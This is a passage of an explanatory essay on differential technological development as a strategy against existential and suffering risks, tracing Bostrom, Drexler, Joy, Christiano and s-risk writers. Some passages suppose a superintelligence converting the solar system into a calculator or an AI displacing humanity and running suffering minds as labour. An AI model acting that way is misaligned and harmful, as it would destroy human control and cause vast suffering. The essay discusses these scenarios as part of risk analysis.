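# Differential technological development as a strategy against astronomical suffering

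## What differential technological development and astronomical suffering mean

Differential technological development is the strategy of trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against dangers from other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the strategy in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on how humanity could die out or permanently fall short of its potential. Since 2013, several writers concerned mainly with suffering have adopted the strategy as a way to prevent astronomical suffering, which means suffering on a far greater scale than any in Earth's history.

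Advances in genetics may let a small group build a pathogen worse than any natural one, but they also lead to better vaccines. For biotechnology, Bostrom recommended more research into vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons as much as possible. Both kinds of technology may well arrive eventually, but a government or a funder can change the order in which they arrive. This changes the period of vulnerability, which is the time between the arrival of a dangerous technology and the deployment of an adequate defence.

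Suppose, for example, that without intervention an engineered pathogen becomes feasible in ten years and a vaccine against it in fifteen, leaving the world exposed for five years. Developing the vaccine three years sooner and delaying the pathogen by two would close the gap without abolishing any technology.

That assumes the vaccine works. Bostrom warned that defence might not keep pace with offence, and pointed to a recent case. Australian researchers trying to design a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones.

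A society worried about a dangerous technology has simpler options than differential development. It could ban the technology, slow all technology down, or speed all of it up. Bans are never perfectly enforced, and how much this matters depends on the technology. Bostrom thought that imperfect enforcement might be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals but hopeless for a self-replicating weapon, because a single breach could be fatal.

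Slowing all research delays the vaccine as well as the pathogen. If all research in the example ran at half speed, the pathogen would arrive in twenty years and the vaccine in thirty. The world would gain a decade of safety but then face ten years of exposure instead of five. According to *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bostrom offered his strategy as an alternative to this kind of general slowdown.

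Doubling the speed of all research would shorten the gap to two and a half years, but the gap would begin in five years. The case for general acceleration rests more on doubt that anyone can make such calculations. Asterisk's *The EA Progress Studies War Is Here and It's a Constructive Dialogue* describes a common reaction within progress studies, a movement that wants to understand and hasten progress, that nobody knows what the long-term future holds or can control how they influence it. If that is right, differential development is hopeless, because it requires predicting which technologies will do harm and then changing when they arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, argue that both are sometimes possible. They give the example of climate change, where prioritizing low-emission technologies reduces the damage from older ones.

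### Existential risk and suffering risk

Which technologies count as dangerous depends on what one is trying to prevent. Bostrom was trying to prevent existential disasters. He defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is only part of this. Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes:

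- Bangs, in which intelligent life from Earth dies out in a relatively sudden disaster.
- Crunches, in which human life goes on but never develops into a far more capable "posthuman" form.
- Shrieks, in which some posthuman form does emerge, but only within a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers, in which a posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value.

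Humanity can survive an existential disaster, such as a repressive world government that never fell. The amount of misery in an event does not determine whether it counts as one. Bostrom excluded a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade, though he thought it would be horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. He also acknowledged that calling extinction a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Most readers will accept this assumption without noticing it, but some people in the later history of the idea reject it.

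*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, is published on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group devoted to preventing such suffering. Althaus and Gloor objected that the category of existential risk lumps together events that lead to vast suffering and events that end humanity or its prospects without causing such suffering. They proposed treating suffering risks, or s-risks, separately, as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here is relative to the future suffering that one should expect and could do something about, so the definition sets no fixed number of victims.

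Astronomical suffering would probably require far more minds than Earth holds today. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni names space settlement and digital minds as two possible sources. Digital minds run on a computer, whether people design them, train them or copy them from a brain. Philosophers disagree about whether such minds could suffer. As a precedent, DiGiovanni points to factory farming, which followed from industrial growth without anyone wishing animals harm. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and by 2020 the figure was about 70 billion.

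DiGiovanni calls this unintended kind of s-risk incidental. Agential s-risks would come from intentional harm, say by a vengeful ruler with powerful technology. Natural s-risks would come from processes that nobody directs, as with wild animal suffering. He thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

Existential risks and s-risks overlap but are not identical. An asteroid that wiped out all life on Earth would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not cause astronomical suffering because nobody would be left to suffer. An artificial intelligence that displaced humanity and ran enormous numbers of suffering minds as labour would be a catastrophe of both kinds. Both scenarios involve extinction, so anyone who counts only extinctions will rate them the same.

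The remaining combination is survival with great suffering. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals and an event that adds 10^25 unhappy ones. Happy individuals would still outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one, so it would be odd to say that the event drastically curtails humanity's potential. They allow that it does in a rather weak sense, because the future would be better still if the added beings were happy too. But the event adds more than a quadrillion times as many unhappy beings as there are people alive today. Althaus and Gloor class it as an s-risk but not an existential risk, so someone looking only for existential risks would miss it.

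### How much suffering weighs against happiness

Whether that future is good on the whole depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, which is how much happiness can, according to one's values, counterbalance a given amount of suffering. If we assume for simplicity that all happy lives are equally good and all unhappy lives equally bad, then at a rate of 100 happy lives to one unhappy life, 10^27 happy lives would counterbalance the 10^25 unhappy ones. The imagined future has a hundred million times that many happy lives. The break-even rate is ten billion to one, so anyone who requires more happy lives than that for each unhappy one has to judge the whole future bad.

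A suffering-focused view is any moral view that prioritizes preventing suffering over creating happiness. Milder versions give suffering more weight, so an act that increases suffering is acceptable only if it also does much more good. On stricter versions, among which DiGiovanni counts negative utilitarianism, preventing some forms of suffering has lexical priority, meaning that it comes first and no amount of happiness can make up for more of that suffering. The philosopher Simon Knutsson goes further and denies that positive welfare exists, so on his view there is none to weigh against suffering.

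A related position, the Asymmetry, concerns only the creation of new beings. Its defenders believe that creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, and that creating one with more happiness than suffering is at best neutral. They can still think that making existing people happier is as important as relieving their suffering. Classical utilitarians, by contrast, may prioritise creating a flourishing future over preventing s-risks if they think s-risks are improbable enough.

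People seem to give suffering slightly more weight than happiness. Across nine experiments with 5,776 participants, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2024) found that people want a population to have more happy than unhappy individuals before they call it good on balance. The participants also thought it good to create new happy people, which defenders of the Asymmetry would not accept.

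Some people give more extreme answers. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, by the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a survey of 99 people in which about 45 percent said no number of extra happy years of life would make them accept one minute of extreme suffering. The sample was small, and the question was about a trade within one's own life, so the survey is weak evidence of how people would judge such trades across whole populations.

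The exchange rate matters for strategy because it helps determine whether a longer future is worth pursuing. Althaus explains this in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* using the exchange rate, which he calls the N-ratio, and the E-ratio, which is the amount of good one expects in the future for each unit of bad. Suppose the E-ratio is 1,000 to 1. Someone who counts each unit of bad 100 times over values the future at 1,000 − 100 = 900 for every unit of bad in it, and has good reason to make sure that the future happens. Someone who counts each unit of bad 10,000 times over gets 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000, and should put improving the future ahead of making it more likely.

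Two people with identical values can therefore end up with opposite priorities, just because one is more optimistic. The spread of opinion here is wide. Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought this far too high, given how little anyone knows, though they agreed that the ratio is probably above one. (Both estimates treat extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally weighty.)

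These figures call for caution, since Althaus himself doubts that happiness and suffering have objective units. In his example, Anna would accept a minute of torture only in return for many years of flourishing, but would accept a week of depression for a single good hour, so no single number describes her values.

People also don't need a high exchange rate to worry about s-risks. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that people who reason from consequences, duties or virtues can all want to prevent vast disasters in which many victims are very badly off. The exchange rate becomes decisive when preventing such a disaster competes with another goal, such as keeping humanity alive.

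### The change of target

Bostrom framed differential technological development as a defence against existential risk and did not measure its success in terms of suffering. He remarked that existential risks "don't currently cause suffering in any living creature" to explain why work against them brings so little emotional reward. Others later applied the strategy to suffering. Brian Tomasik did so in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013), where he quoted a definition based on reducing risk and wrote that he would replace risk with "suffering".

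Changing that one word can change how we judge a technology such as disaster shelters. Shelters plausibly improve humanity's odds of surviving a catastrophe, so anyone who wants to prevent extinction will count them as protective. Althaus and Gloor worry that shelters may also make the future worse in expectation, because they assume the survivors would rebuild with worse values and fiercer arms races than today's. That assumption is open to doubt, and they offer no evidence for it. They prefer measures that make the world more stable, because these plausibly improve both the chance of survival and the quality of what follows.

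They urge people with suffering-focused views to cooperate with efforts to keep humanity alive rather than obstruct them. They argue that other people's values have their own legitimacy, and that the two camps will do better by working together than by fighting while most of the world ignores the long-term future.

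## Bostrom's first statement of the idea, 2001 to 2002

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, and each part had an advocate before Bostrom combined them. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), wanted to build a defence against tiny machines that could copy themselves. The computer scientist Bill Joy, in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), thought such a defence would be as dangerous as the machines and wanted people to give up some of the research instead. Nobody had built such a machine, so both argued from what physics and biology seemed to allow.

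### Active shields and relinquishment

Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that could make almost anything, including more assemblers. He expected them to bring great wealth, but he also warned that artificial "bacteria" that fed on anything could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Such replicators could devastate the Earth starting from one speck of ordinary matter, while doing so with nuclear bombs would take masses of special hardware and rare isotopes.

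He thought the dangerous machines would come before the defences against them. A replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can stop replicators, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Engineers would also need assemblers to build the defence, so they could not finish it before the danger existed. Preparing designs in advance would help, but probably not enough to prevent a "time of danger".

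To get through that time, Drexler proposed several ways to slow development. Engineers could give replicators a counter that stops them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin". The public could have limited assemblers, which would make houses, cars and toothbrushes but not weapons. Scientists could experiment inside sealed, thumb-sized laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone tried to break in. With these available, few people would have a scientific or economic reason to develop unrestricted assemblers. The first developers could also destroy the records of how they had done it.

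None of this would hold forever, because some people would keep trying for the sake of power. Only totalitarian policing could stop them indefinitely, and Drexler considered that about as dangerous as what it would prevent. The delay would give engineers time to build an "active shield", an automated defence made of nanomachines that would fight dangerous replicators much as white blood cells fight germs. Competing teams would design attackers and defenders inside the sealed laboratories, then test the most promising shields in Earthlike environments in space.

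As evidence that a shield was possible, Drexler pointed out that living things still defend themselves successfully against germs after a billion years of conflict. But germs also kill many organisms, and a shield for the whole biosphere might not get a second chance. His better argument was that the defenders could have a head start. If the first group to build assemblers also had automated engineering a million times faster than human engineers, it would make a million years' worth of progress in one year. This assumes that the leading group is well ahead and has good intentions, and Drexler asked readers to pretend, for simplicity, that the good guys were making its policy.

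He opposed national bans because a democracy that stopped its own research might let a more repressive state take the lead. He thought a verifiable worldwide ban was more promising, but harder to achieve than a nuclear treaty, partly because the technology was less well defined.

Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had enjoyed Drexler's book in the 1980s, but when he reread it in 1999, he found some of its safeguards naive. He thought the shield could develop an autoimmune problem and attack the biosphere itself. He expected shields against engineered organisms and robots to have similar problems and to come too late. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", limiting the most dangerous technologies by not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

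Bostrom took biological weapons as his model. The United States abandoned its programme unilaterally, reasoning that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for terrorists or hostile states to copy. Treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993.

Joy admitted that the new technologies would be harder to give up than the old weapons. Governments had developed those weapons largely in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics for profit. The work would not need large facilities or rare raw materials. Inspectors would have to check commercial research on an unprecedented scale, and people who valued privacy and trade secrets would resist. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, answered in *Promise and Peril* (2000) that these developments were inevitable, and called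 for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

Bostrom knew this debate well. He cited Drexler's book, thanked Joy for discussions, and presented an early version of his paper in April 2001 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had started. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), Michael Nielsen of the Astera Institute comments on Bostrom's passage paragraph by paragraph and remarks that only the term was new. Drexler had already planned to hold replicators back until a shield was ready, and Bostrom extended this plan into a rule for technology in general.

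### From leaky bans to the order of arrival

Bostrom began by claiming that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. He had in mind a world like today's, with many independent powers and fairly limited surveillance, and technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. Joy, alarmed by the same features, had concluded that humanity had to give such technologies up, which Bostrom thought was probably impossible.

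Bostrom then points out that a ban with some violations may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals but not for self-replicating weapons. So permanent bans are least reliable for some of the technologies people most want to ban.

Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast various technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive, which led him to the idea of differential technological development. How much influence people have depends on who they are. A charity may be able to speed up a vaccine, while a coalition of states can also inspect laboratories and restrict exports. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack, because once many people share a secret, it is extremely hard to stop it from spreading further.

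This argument counts against relying on a ban forever. But a ban that fails after ten years may still have delayed the technology by ten years, and delaying dangerous technologies is one of the strategy's two parts.

Bostrom supported using force, if necessary, to delay a dangerous technology. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a general-purpose assembler, designs for dangerous replicators were already on the internet, other laboratories were close behind, and a reliable defence would take much longer to develop. He proposed that a coalition of states temporarily limit the uses of assemblers and monitor compliance. The coalition should first press reluctant states to join. If persuasion failed, it should threaten or use force, even against a state that had not attacked anyone, because he considered developing the technology without adequate regulation an act of aggression.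 The force should be no greater than necessary, and it might be appropriate to compensate the people of the offending country.

This conclusion is easier to accept in the example than in practice. Bostrom stipulated that everyone can predict which technology will be easier to build, but real governments would be acting on disputed forecasts. He also cited an argument that nanotechnology would give rival states strong incentives to strike first in a crisis. A public policy of pre-emptive attack could strengthen those incentives.

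### The period of vulnerability in numbers

The pathogen example in the previous section counted only the years of exposure. Adding an annual risk shows how much those years matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon arrives in year 10, a complete defence arrives in year 20, and each year between them carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten years is 0.98^10, or about 81.7 percent, which leaves a chance of catastrophe of about 18.3 percent. For a gap of n years, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^n.

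| Illustrative policy | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 18.3% |
| Defence five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Weapon five years later | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 9.6% |
| Both five years later | Year 15 | Year 25 | 10 | 18.3% |
| All research at half speed | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 | 33.2% |

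Delaying both technologies equally gives people five more safe years at the start but does not change the total risk. Slowing all research to half speed makes things worse, as it did in the pathogen example.

That last result depends on the assumption that danger accumulates with time, for example because war could break out in any year. If the danger came from a fixed number of risky experiments, working at half speed would spread them over twice as many years and leave the total danger unchanged. Slower research might reduce it if scientists used the extra time to make each experiment safer.

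The defence may also be incomplete. If it removed 90 percent of the annual risk, the remaining 0.2 percent a year would add up to about 18.1 percent over the following century, almost as much as the original gap. Bostrom argued that even if the world had a defence against a limited nanotech attack, states could still build up arsenals against each other until a war broke out. He noted that the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union had happened even though people had predicted it.

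Making each year of exposure safer would also reduce the danger, without changing when anything arrives. Cutting the annual risk from 2 to 1 percent over the original ten years lowers the total risk to 9.6 percent, about the same as halving the gap. Export controls, inspections and better relations between states could all reduce the annual risk.

One of Nielsen's criticisms is that Bostrom was too dismissive of bans. Nielsen compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are well worth having. He also doubts that commercial potential is a fixed property of a technology. Public opposition has plausibly stopped or considerably delayed some nuclear technologies, even without a direct ban, by making them expensive to develop. Monopolies can also prevent a technology from spreading for a long time. ASML, a Dutch company, has a near-monopoly on the advanced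 machines that print computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China.

The best reply to the last two examples is that Bostrom was worried about technologies without a bottleneck, and both of these have one. Nuclear power needs special materials and large plants, and ASML's machines are extraordinarily hard to make.

The comparison with locks is harder to answer, and the numbers partly support it. An imperfect ban that halved the annual risk would be worth about as much as having the defence five years sooner. But if the defence never came, even a 1 percent annual risk would become a 63.4 percent risk over a century. So imperfect bans are valuable while people work on a defence, but they are a poor substitute for it.

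### Which technologies to hurry

Vaccines and sensors are relatively easy cases for the strategy because they mostly help defenders. Bostrom considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be neutral for security, unless they happen in countries "we identify as responsible". There, they are an advantage because they widen the lead over potential enemies. Such developments may also help against natural hazards.

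The exception is hard to apply because almost every government considers itself responsible. If two rivals both follow the rule, each has a reason to hurry the same research to stay ahead. Arms races happen this way, and elsewhere in the paper Bostrom recommended moving gradually from national strength toward an international security system that could prevent them.

Nielsen raises a different worry, that neutral developments shift power within a society toward people who favour technological solutions and reflect an assumption that the cure for technology is more technology. In Bostrom's defence, he also wanted to promote peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper, but he didn't think these were the best use of scarce money. He wrote that a million dollars could make a vast difference to research on existential risks but very little to world peace.

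#### Superintelligence

Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up includes superintelligence, a mind with far greater intellectual abilities than any human, even though he knew it could kill everyone. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator.

Bostrom argued that humanity will have to face the danger from superintelligence at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence would help with other dangers. It could advise on policy, and it could speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and an adequate defence. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom allowed one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to upload a human mind, that is, copy it from a brain to a computer.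 If uploading turned out to be a significantly better route to superintelligence than artificial intelligence, there would be a case for developing nanotechnology first.

Nielsen objects that the benefit is "not obvious at all", because a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. In the worked example, if superintelligence made all research ten times faster, the ten-year gap would shrink to one year and the risk would fall from 18.3 to 2 percent. If it also made an attack ten times as likely in any given year, the risk would be 20 percent, slightly higher than the original 18.3. Faster research therefore helps only if it shortens the gap by a larger factor than it raises the annual risk, and Bostrom gave no estimate of either.

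Nielsen also suspects that fashion influences which technologies people regard as protective. In 2002 more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence, and by 2024 this had reversed. Bostrom can answer that his argument depends on which technology would help with the other, not on which one people fear. Nielsen now finds it plausible that superintelligence will be essential for developing defences, though this unsettles him.

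I think the weakest step is a different one.

Even if humanity has to face superintelligence eventually, it may be better to do so later, because waiting may give researchers time to make the transition safer. Bostrom gave this point much more weight in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

#### Intelligence enhancement and surveillance

Bostrom also wanted to pursue intelligence enhancement, information technology and surveillance "as vigorously as possible". The first two could make people smarter, individually and collectively, and surveillance could make it easier to enforce necessary regulation. Better surveillance would also weaken his premise that bans do not reliably stop development, since he had attributed that partly to limited surveillance.

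Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that intelligence enhancement can make evil people better at pursuing evil ends, and that dictators can use surveillance. He still thought the technologies well worth promoting on balance. For surveillance, he favoured the writer David Brin's two-way transparency, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them.

Nielsen, by contrast, expects surveillance to increase risk by default, though he is interested in designs for provably beneficial surveillance, which he calls speculative. Two-way transparency would address his concern only if governments built it, and a ruler who wants to watch everyone has little reason to accept being watched. Drexler had already warned that states could fill the environment with miniature listening devices and use artificial intelligence to monitor what they picked up.

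Bostrom's own paper gives another reason for caution, since he thought advanced surveillance could help protect a bad world government from rebellion and so make it permanent. In the worked example, surveillance that halved the annual risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 8.7 percentage points. If it raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than that, it would increase existential risk overall.

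### Why a permanent halt was not an option

Besides the practical problem that people evade bans, Bostrom had a second reason against giving up technology, which comes from his definition of existential risk. In his view, humanity's potential includes developing into a far more capable posthuman civilization. If technological progress stopped for good, humanity would never get there, so he counted a permanent halt as an existential disaster, of the type he called a "crunch".

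Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technological development as an existential disaster, however peaceful and contented the people living under it might be. Continuing development is therefore better than a permanent halt by this standard, even before anyone estimates the risk. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. If it is 25 percent, continuing leaves a 75 percent chance of avoiding disaster, while a permanent halt leaves none. A permanent halt therefore fails his rule of thumb, Maxipok, which was to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential disaster.

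After a temporary pause, humanity could still reach its potential, but Bostrom noted that even a pause could be disastrous under some values. If a posthuman future is desirable partly because people alive today would get to enjoy it, a smooth transition eighty years from now would come too late for nearly all of them. He left open whether to value the future in this way.

Someone who cares only about minimizing suffering has no reason to accept the definition, because failing to create a happy posthuman civilization does not make anyone suffer. A permanent halt might even prevent the worst outcomes, because it would probably rule out large-scale space settlement and digital minds, two possible sources of astronomical suffering.

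A halt would still be unattractive in practice. It would leave today's diseases, factory farms and wild animal suffering in place, and remove the hope that new technology might relieve them. The leaks would also remain, and enforcing a halt everywhere and forever would probably take something like the totalitarian policing that Drexler feared. A regime with that much power could itself cause a great deal of suffering. So a suffering reducer can still prefer differential development to a ban, but has to argue for it from the likely consequences rather than from Bostrom's definition.

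### Where suffering fits in the four classes

Bostrom sorted disasters by what happens to humanity's potential, so the same class can contain futures with very different amounts of suffering. Most bangs would end human suffering along with human life, although the disaster itself could be agonizing. Wild animals would go on as before if, for example, a virus killed only humans. The main way a bang could lead to new suffering is a takeover by machines that can suffer or that create other minds that can.

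Crunches can be miserable. For example, a repressive world government might keep billions of people in fear for centuries. But people in a crunch never reach the posthuman stage, so they would probably lack the means to create suffering on an astronomical scale.

Astronomical suffering fits more naturally among the shrieks, because they combine advanced technology with a narrow set of values. In one of Bostrom's examples, an uploaded person becomes superintelligent first, prevents others from catching up and shapes the world to suit its selfish preferences. In the worst case, he wrote, such a world would be "worse than worthless". That phrase comes close to the later idea of an s-risk, but he didn't develop it. He counted the scenario as a disaster because it would realize so little of what was possible, and by that measure an empty world and a world full of torture can be equally bad.

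Bostrom's other shrieks include a flawed superintelligence and a totalitarian world government. Drexler thought a totalitarian state with assemblers and advanced artificial intelligence would probably kill the people it might otherwise have enslaved, because it would no longer need human workers. He saw some consolation in this, but there is none if the rulers are sadistic or if the workers that replace humans can suffer too.

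Whimpers are harder to judge. Bostrom imagined digital minds that copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Minds that spent resources on unproductive "hobbies", including much of what people now value, would lose ground to minds that only worked and multiplied. He noted that the winners might not be conscious. If so, they would not suffer, so someone focused on reducing suffering would have much less to fear from this future than Bostrom did. But if the winners were conscious, competition would favour whatever feelings made them productive, and those could include pain.

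Bostrom thought the only way to prevent this might be a singleton, meaning a single agent at the highest level of organization, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. A singleton could protect minds from ruthless competition, but in the wrong hands it could also become one of the regimes he listed as shrieks.

These differences affect which technologies are worth speeding up. Suppose better surveillance lowers the chance of a bang by five percentage points and raises the chance of a cruel, permanent dictatorship by three. By Bostrom's rule this is an improvement, because the total chance of existential disaster falls by two points. Someone trying to minimize suffering might well reject the technology, because it makes extinction less likely and a future full of suffering more likely.

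## How the idea grew up to Superintelligence, 2003 to 2014

In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive early because it could help with other dangers. By the time he published *Superintelligence* in 2014, he still expected that help but thought a later arrival would probably be safer. He now thought the speed of progress matters less than how well prepared people are, and which technologies they already have, when a dangerous one arrives. His reasons go back to a paper about what is lost when technology is delayed.

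### Why safety outweighs haste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, a civilization might get 10^42 computer operations per second from each. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so the supercluster could run about 10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38 simulated people at a time. A century of delay therefore loses roughly 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 per second. Even if we count only biological humans, at ten billion per star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives per second.

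Bostrom concluded that safety should come first, despite this apparently overwhelming case for speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, and if a civilization could use the supercluster for one billion of them, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value. A one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never getting there would lose a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in ten million.

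The huge numbers of lives cancel out of this comparison because they appear on both sides. All that matters is that the future could be very long compared with any delay people are likely to cause. But this doesn't mean that delay is good. A delay that leaves the risk unchanged is a pure loss, and delaying everything equally usually leaves it unchanged. Changing the order in which technologies arrive is more promising because it can change the risk.

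According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Astronomical waste*, people often use the phrase to mean the loss from failing to expand into space, not the loss from expanding late. Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delay, but he concluded that failure is the bigger worry.

Haste looks better on a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts lives short, by about 40 years each for the six billion people alive in 2003. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, existential risk would be a very important problem, comparable to poverty and disease. But Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of their living that long below 1 percent, since someone might find a way to halt ageing. The benefit could be billions of years of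 excellent life, so even a small chance of it might be worth a lot. People with this view must therefore weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age while they wait.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom illustrated the trade-off with made-up numbers. Suppose 1 percent of people die each year, and creating superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. Then getting it a year sooner might be worth raising the risk to 21 percent. But most of those who die in a given year are old or frail, so most people would rather wait another year if that cut the risk by a percentage point. If they voted every year, they might postpone superintelligence forever, even though everyone agreed it should happen eventually.

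Bostrom assumed that the future lives would be worth living and counted each one as a gain. Someone with a suffering-focused view would ask how many of the 10^38 minds would suffer.

### Why faster growth matters less in the long run

The computer scientist Paul Christiano made a different case against haste in 2014. He was responding to the common argument that progress has made life much better, so more of it should be very valuable. He agreed that this holds over the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred, and he thought that society underestimates how much people gain from growth.

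Christiano's disagreement was about the far future. Better technology improves life now and makes further improvements easier, which explains why progress and wellbeing have risen together. But growth has physical limits. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years would become about 10^86 times larger, but our galaxy has only around 10^68 atoms. Long before that, growth would have to slow to almost nothing. People living afterwards would be about equally well off whether their ancestors had reached the limit early or late. Christiano imagined replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The nineteenth century would be much more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would happen a hundred years sooner.

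Christiano argued that people themselves create almost all the problems that could permanently change the future, so progress brings those problems closer at nearly the same rate as it brings solutions. This was his answer to the natural objection that a richer society can cope better with disasters. Bostrom made a similar argument with an imaginary "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything and so changes only when events happen.

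Natural disasters are an exception, because an asteroid could strike before we develop a defence. A commenter raised this with Christiano, along with the possibility of hostile aliens. Christiano put such dangers at less than 0.01 percent a year, and the commenter replied that even this adds up to about 10 percent over a thousand years. That is correct, but most of that risk would be hard to avoid by speeding up progress. If humanity needed a thousand years to become safe from these dangers, getting there ten years sooner would avoid less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. Doubling the speed of progress for the whole period, which nobody knows how to do, would avoid about 4.6 points.

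I'd be more worried that Christiano underestimated how growth affects people's behaviour.

Christiano accepted that people in a fast-growing economy might be more generous or more willing to cooperate, but he thought the evidence was speculative. He also distinguished being rich from getting rich quickly. If wealth makes people nicer, they will be just as nice at a given level of wealth however long they took to reach it, so only the effects of rapid growth itself count in favour of speed.

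He judged, without calculating it, that differential progress is about ten times as important as progress overall. He found this conclusion painful because slower growth would hurt people alive today and their children.

### From technology to ideas

The aim of having solutions arrive before problems applies to knowledge in general as well as to technology, and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had already extended the strategy this way in 2012. They were writing about the possibility that AI might improve rapidly until it far surpassed humans. They thought a good outcome would depend partly on solving certain problems in value theory and decision theory, which studies how agents should choose, before anyone built such an AI. Solving a philosophical problem isn't usually called developing a technology, so they recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means putting knowledge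 that reduces risk ahead of knowledge that increases it. For AI, this meant that safety research should outpace research on making systems more capable.

Convergence Analysis, a group that works on existential risk, later proposed a still wider category, "differential progress", which also includes changes that aren't intellectual. For example, a country that adopts democracy today may need political campaigning more than new ideas, since democracy was invented long ago. "Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad. The group lists economic growth both among the things that might reduce risk and among those that might increase it.

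Some good things, such as bednets, may not be differential progress, because they save children's lives but may have little effect on existential risk. Slowing down a hugely beneficial technology that is only very slightly risky would count as differential progress but would be a bad idea. Convergence Analysis also suggests, tentatively, that speeding up protective work is often better than obstructing dangerous work, because people like having funding and access to knowledge and will resist losing them.

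According to the EA Forum, Bostrom's more recent publications also use "technology" broadly enough to include ideologies and the design of institutions, which makes his original strategy roughly equivalent to differential progress. The wider version covers important things that the narrow one leaves out, but it is harder to apply because the effects of an ideology are much less predictable than those of a vaccine.

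### Is it futile to steer technology?

Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* starts with an objection to the whole strategy. When a policymaker wants to cut funding for a dangerous field, scientists often reply that the cut would be futile because someone will develop the technology anyway. Bostrom noticed that they almost never say this when a policymaker wants to increase their funding, though the same logic implies that the extra money would be wasted.

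Scientists may be biased in favour of research, but Bostrom also suggested a more respectable explanation. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that invents it and does greater harm to the world. If another country will develop it anyway, refraining won't prevent the harm, so even an altruist might want the benefit for their own country. But every country can reason this way, so they may build something they would all be better off without.

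For the sake of argument, Bostrom accepted what he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology could give them. He compared research to pouring sand into a large box. You can choose where the sand piles up first, but the box will fill if you keep pouring. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* has a stronger version that covers every capability the laws of physics allow.

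Steering technology can still be useful even if the conjecture is true, because it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and what the world is like at the time. Research might also stop before everything has been invented, for example because of an existential disaster. So Bostrom kept his strategy and restated it as a principle. The 2002 version singled out technologies that reduce "hazards posed by other technologies", while the new one singles out those that raise or lower existential risk, including risk from nature.

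#### If some technologies never have to arrive

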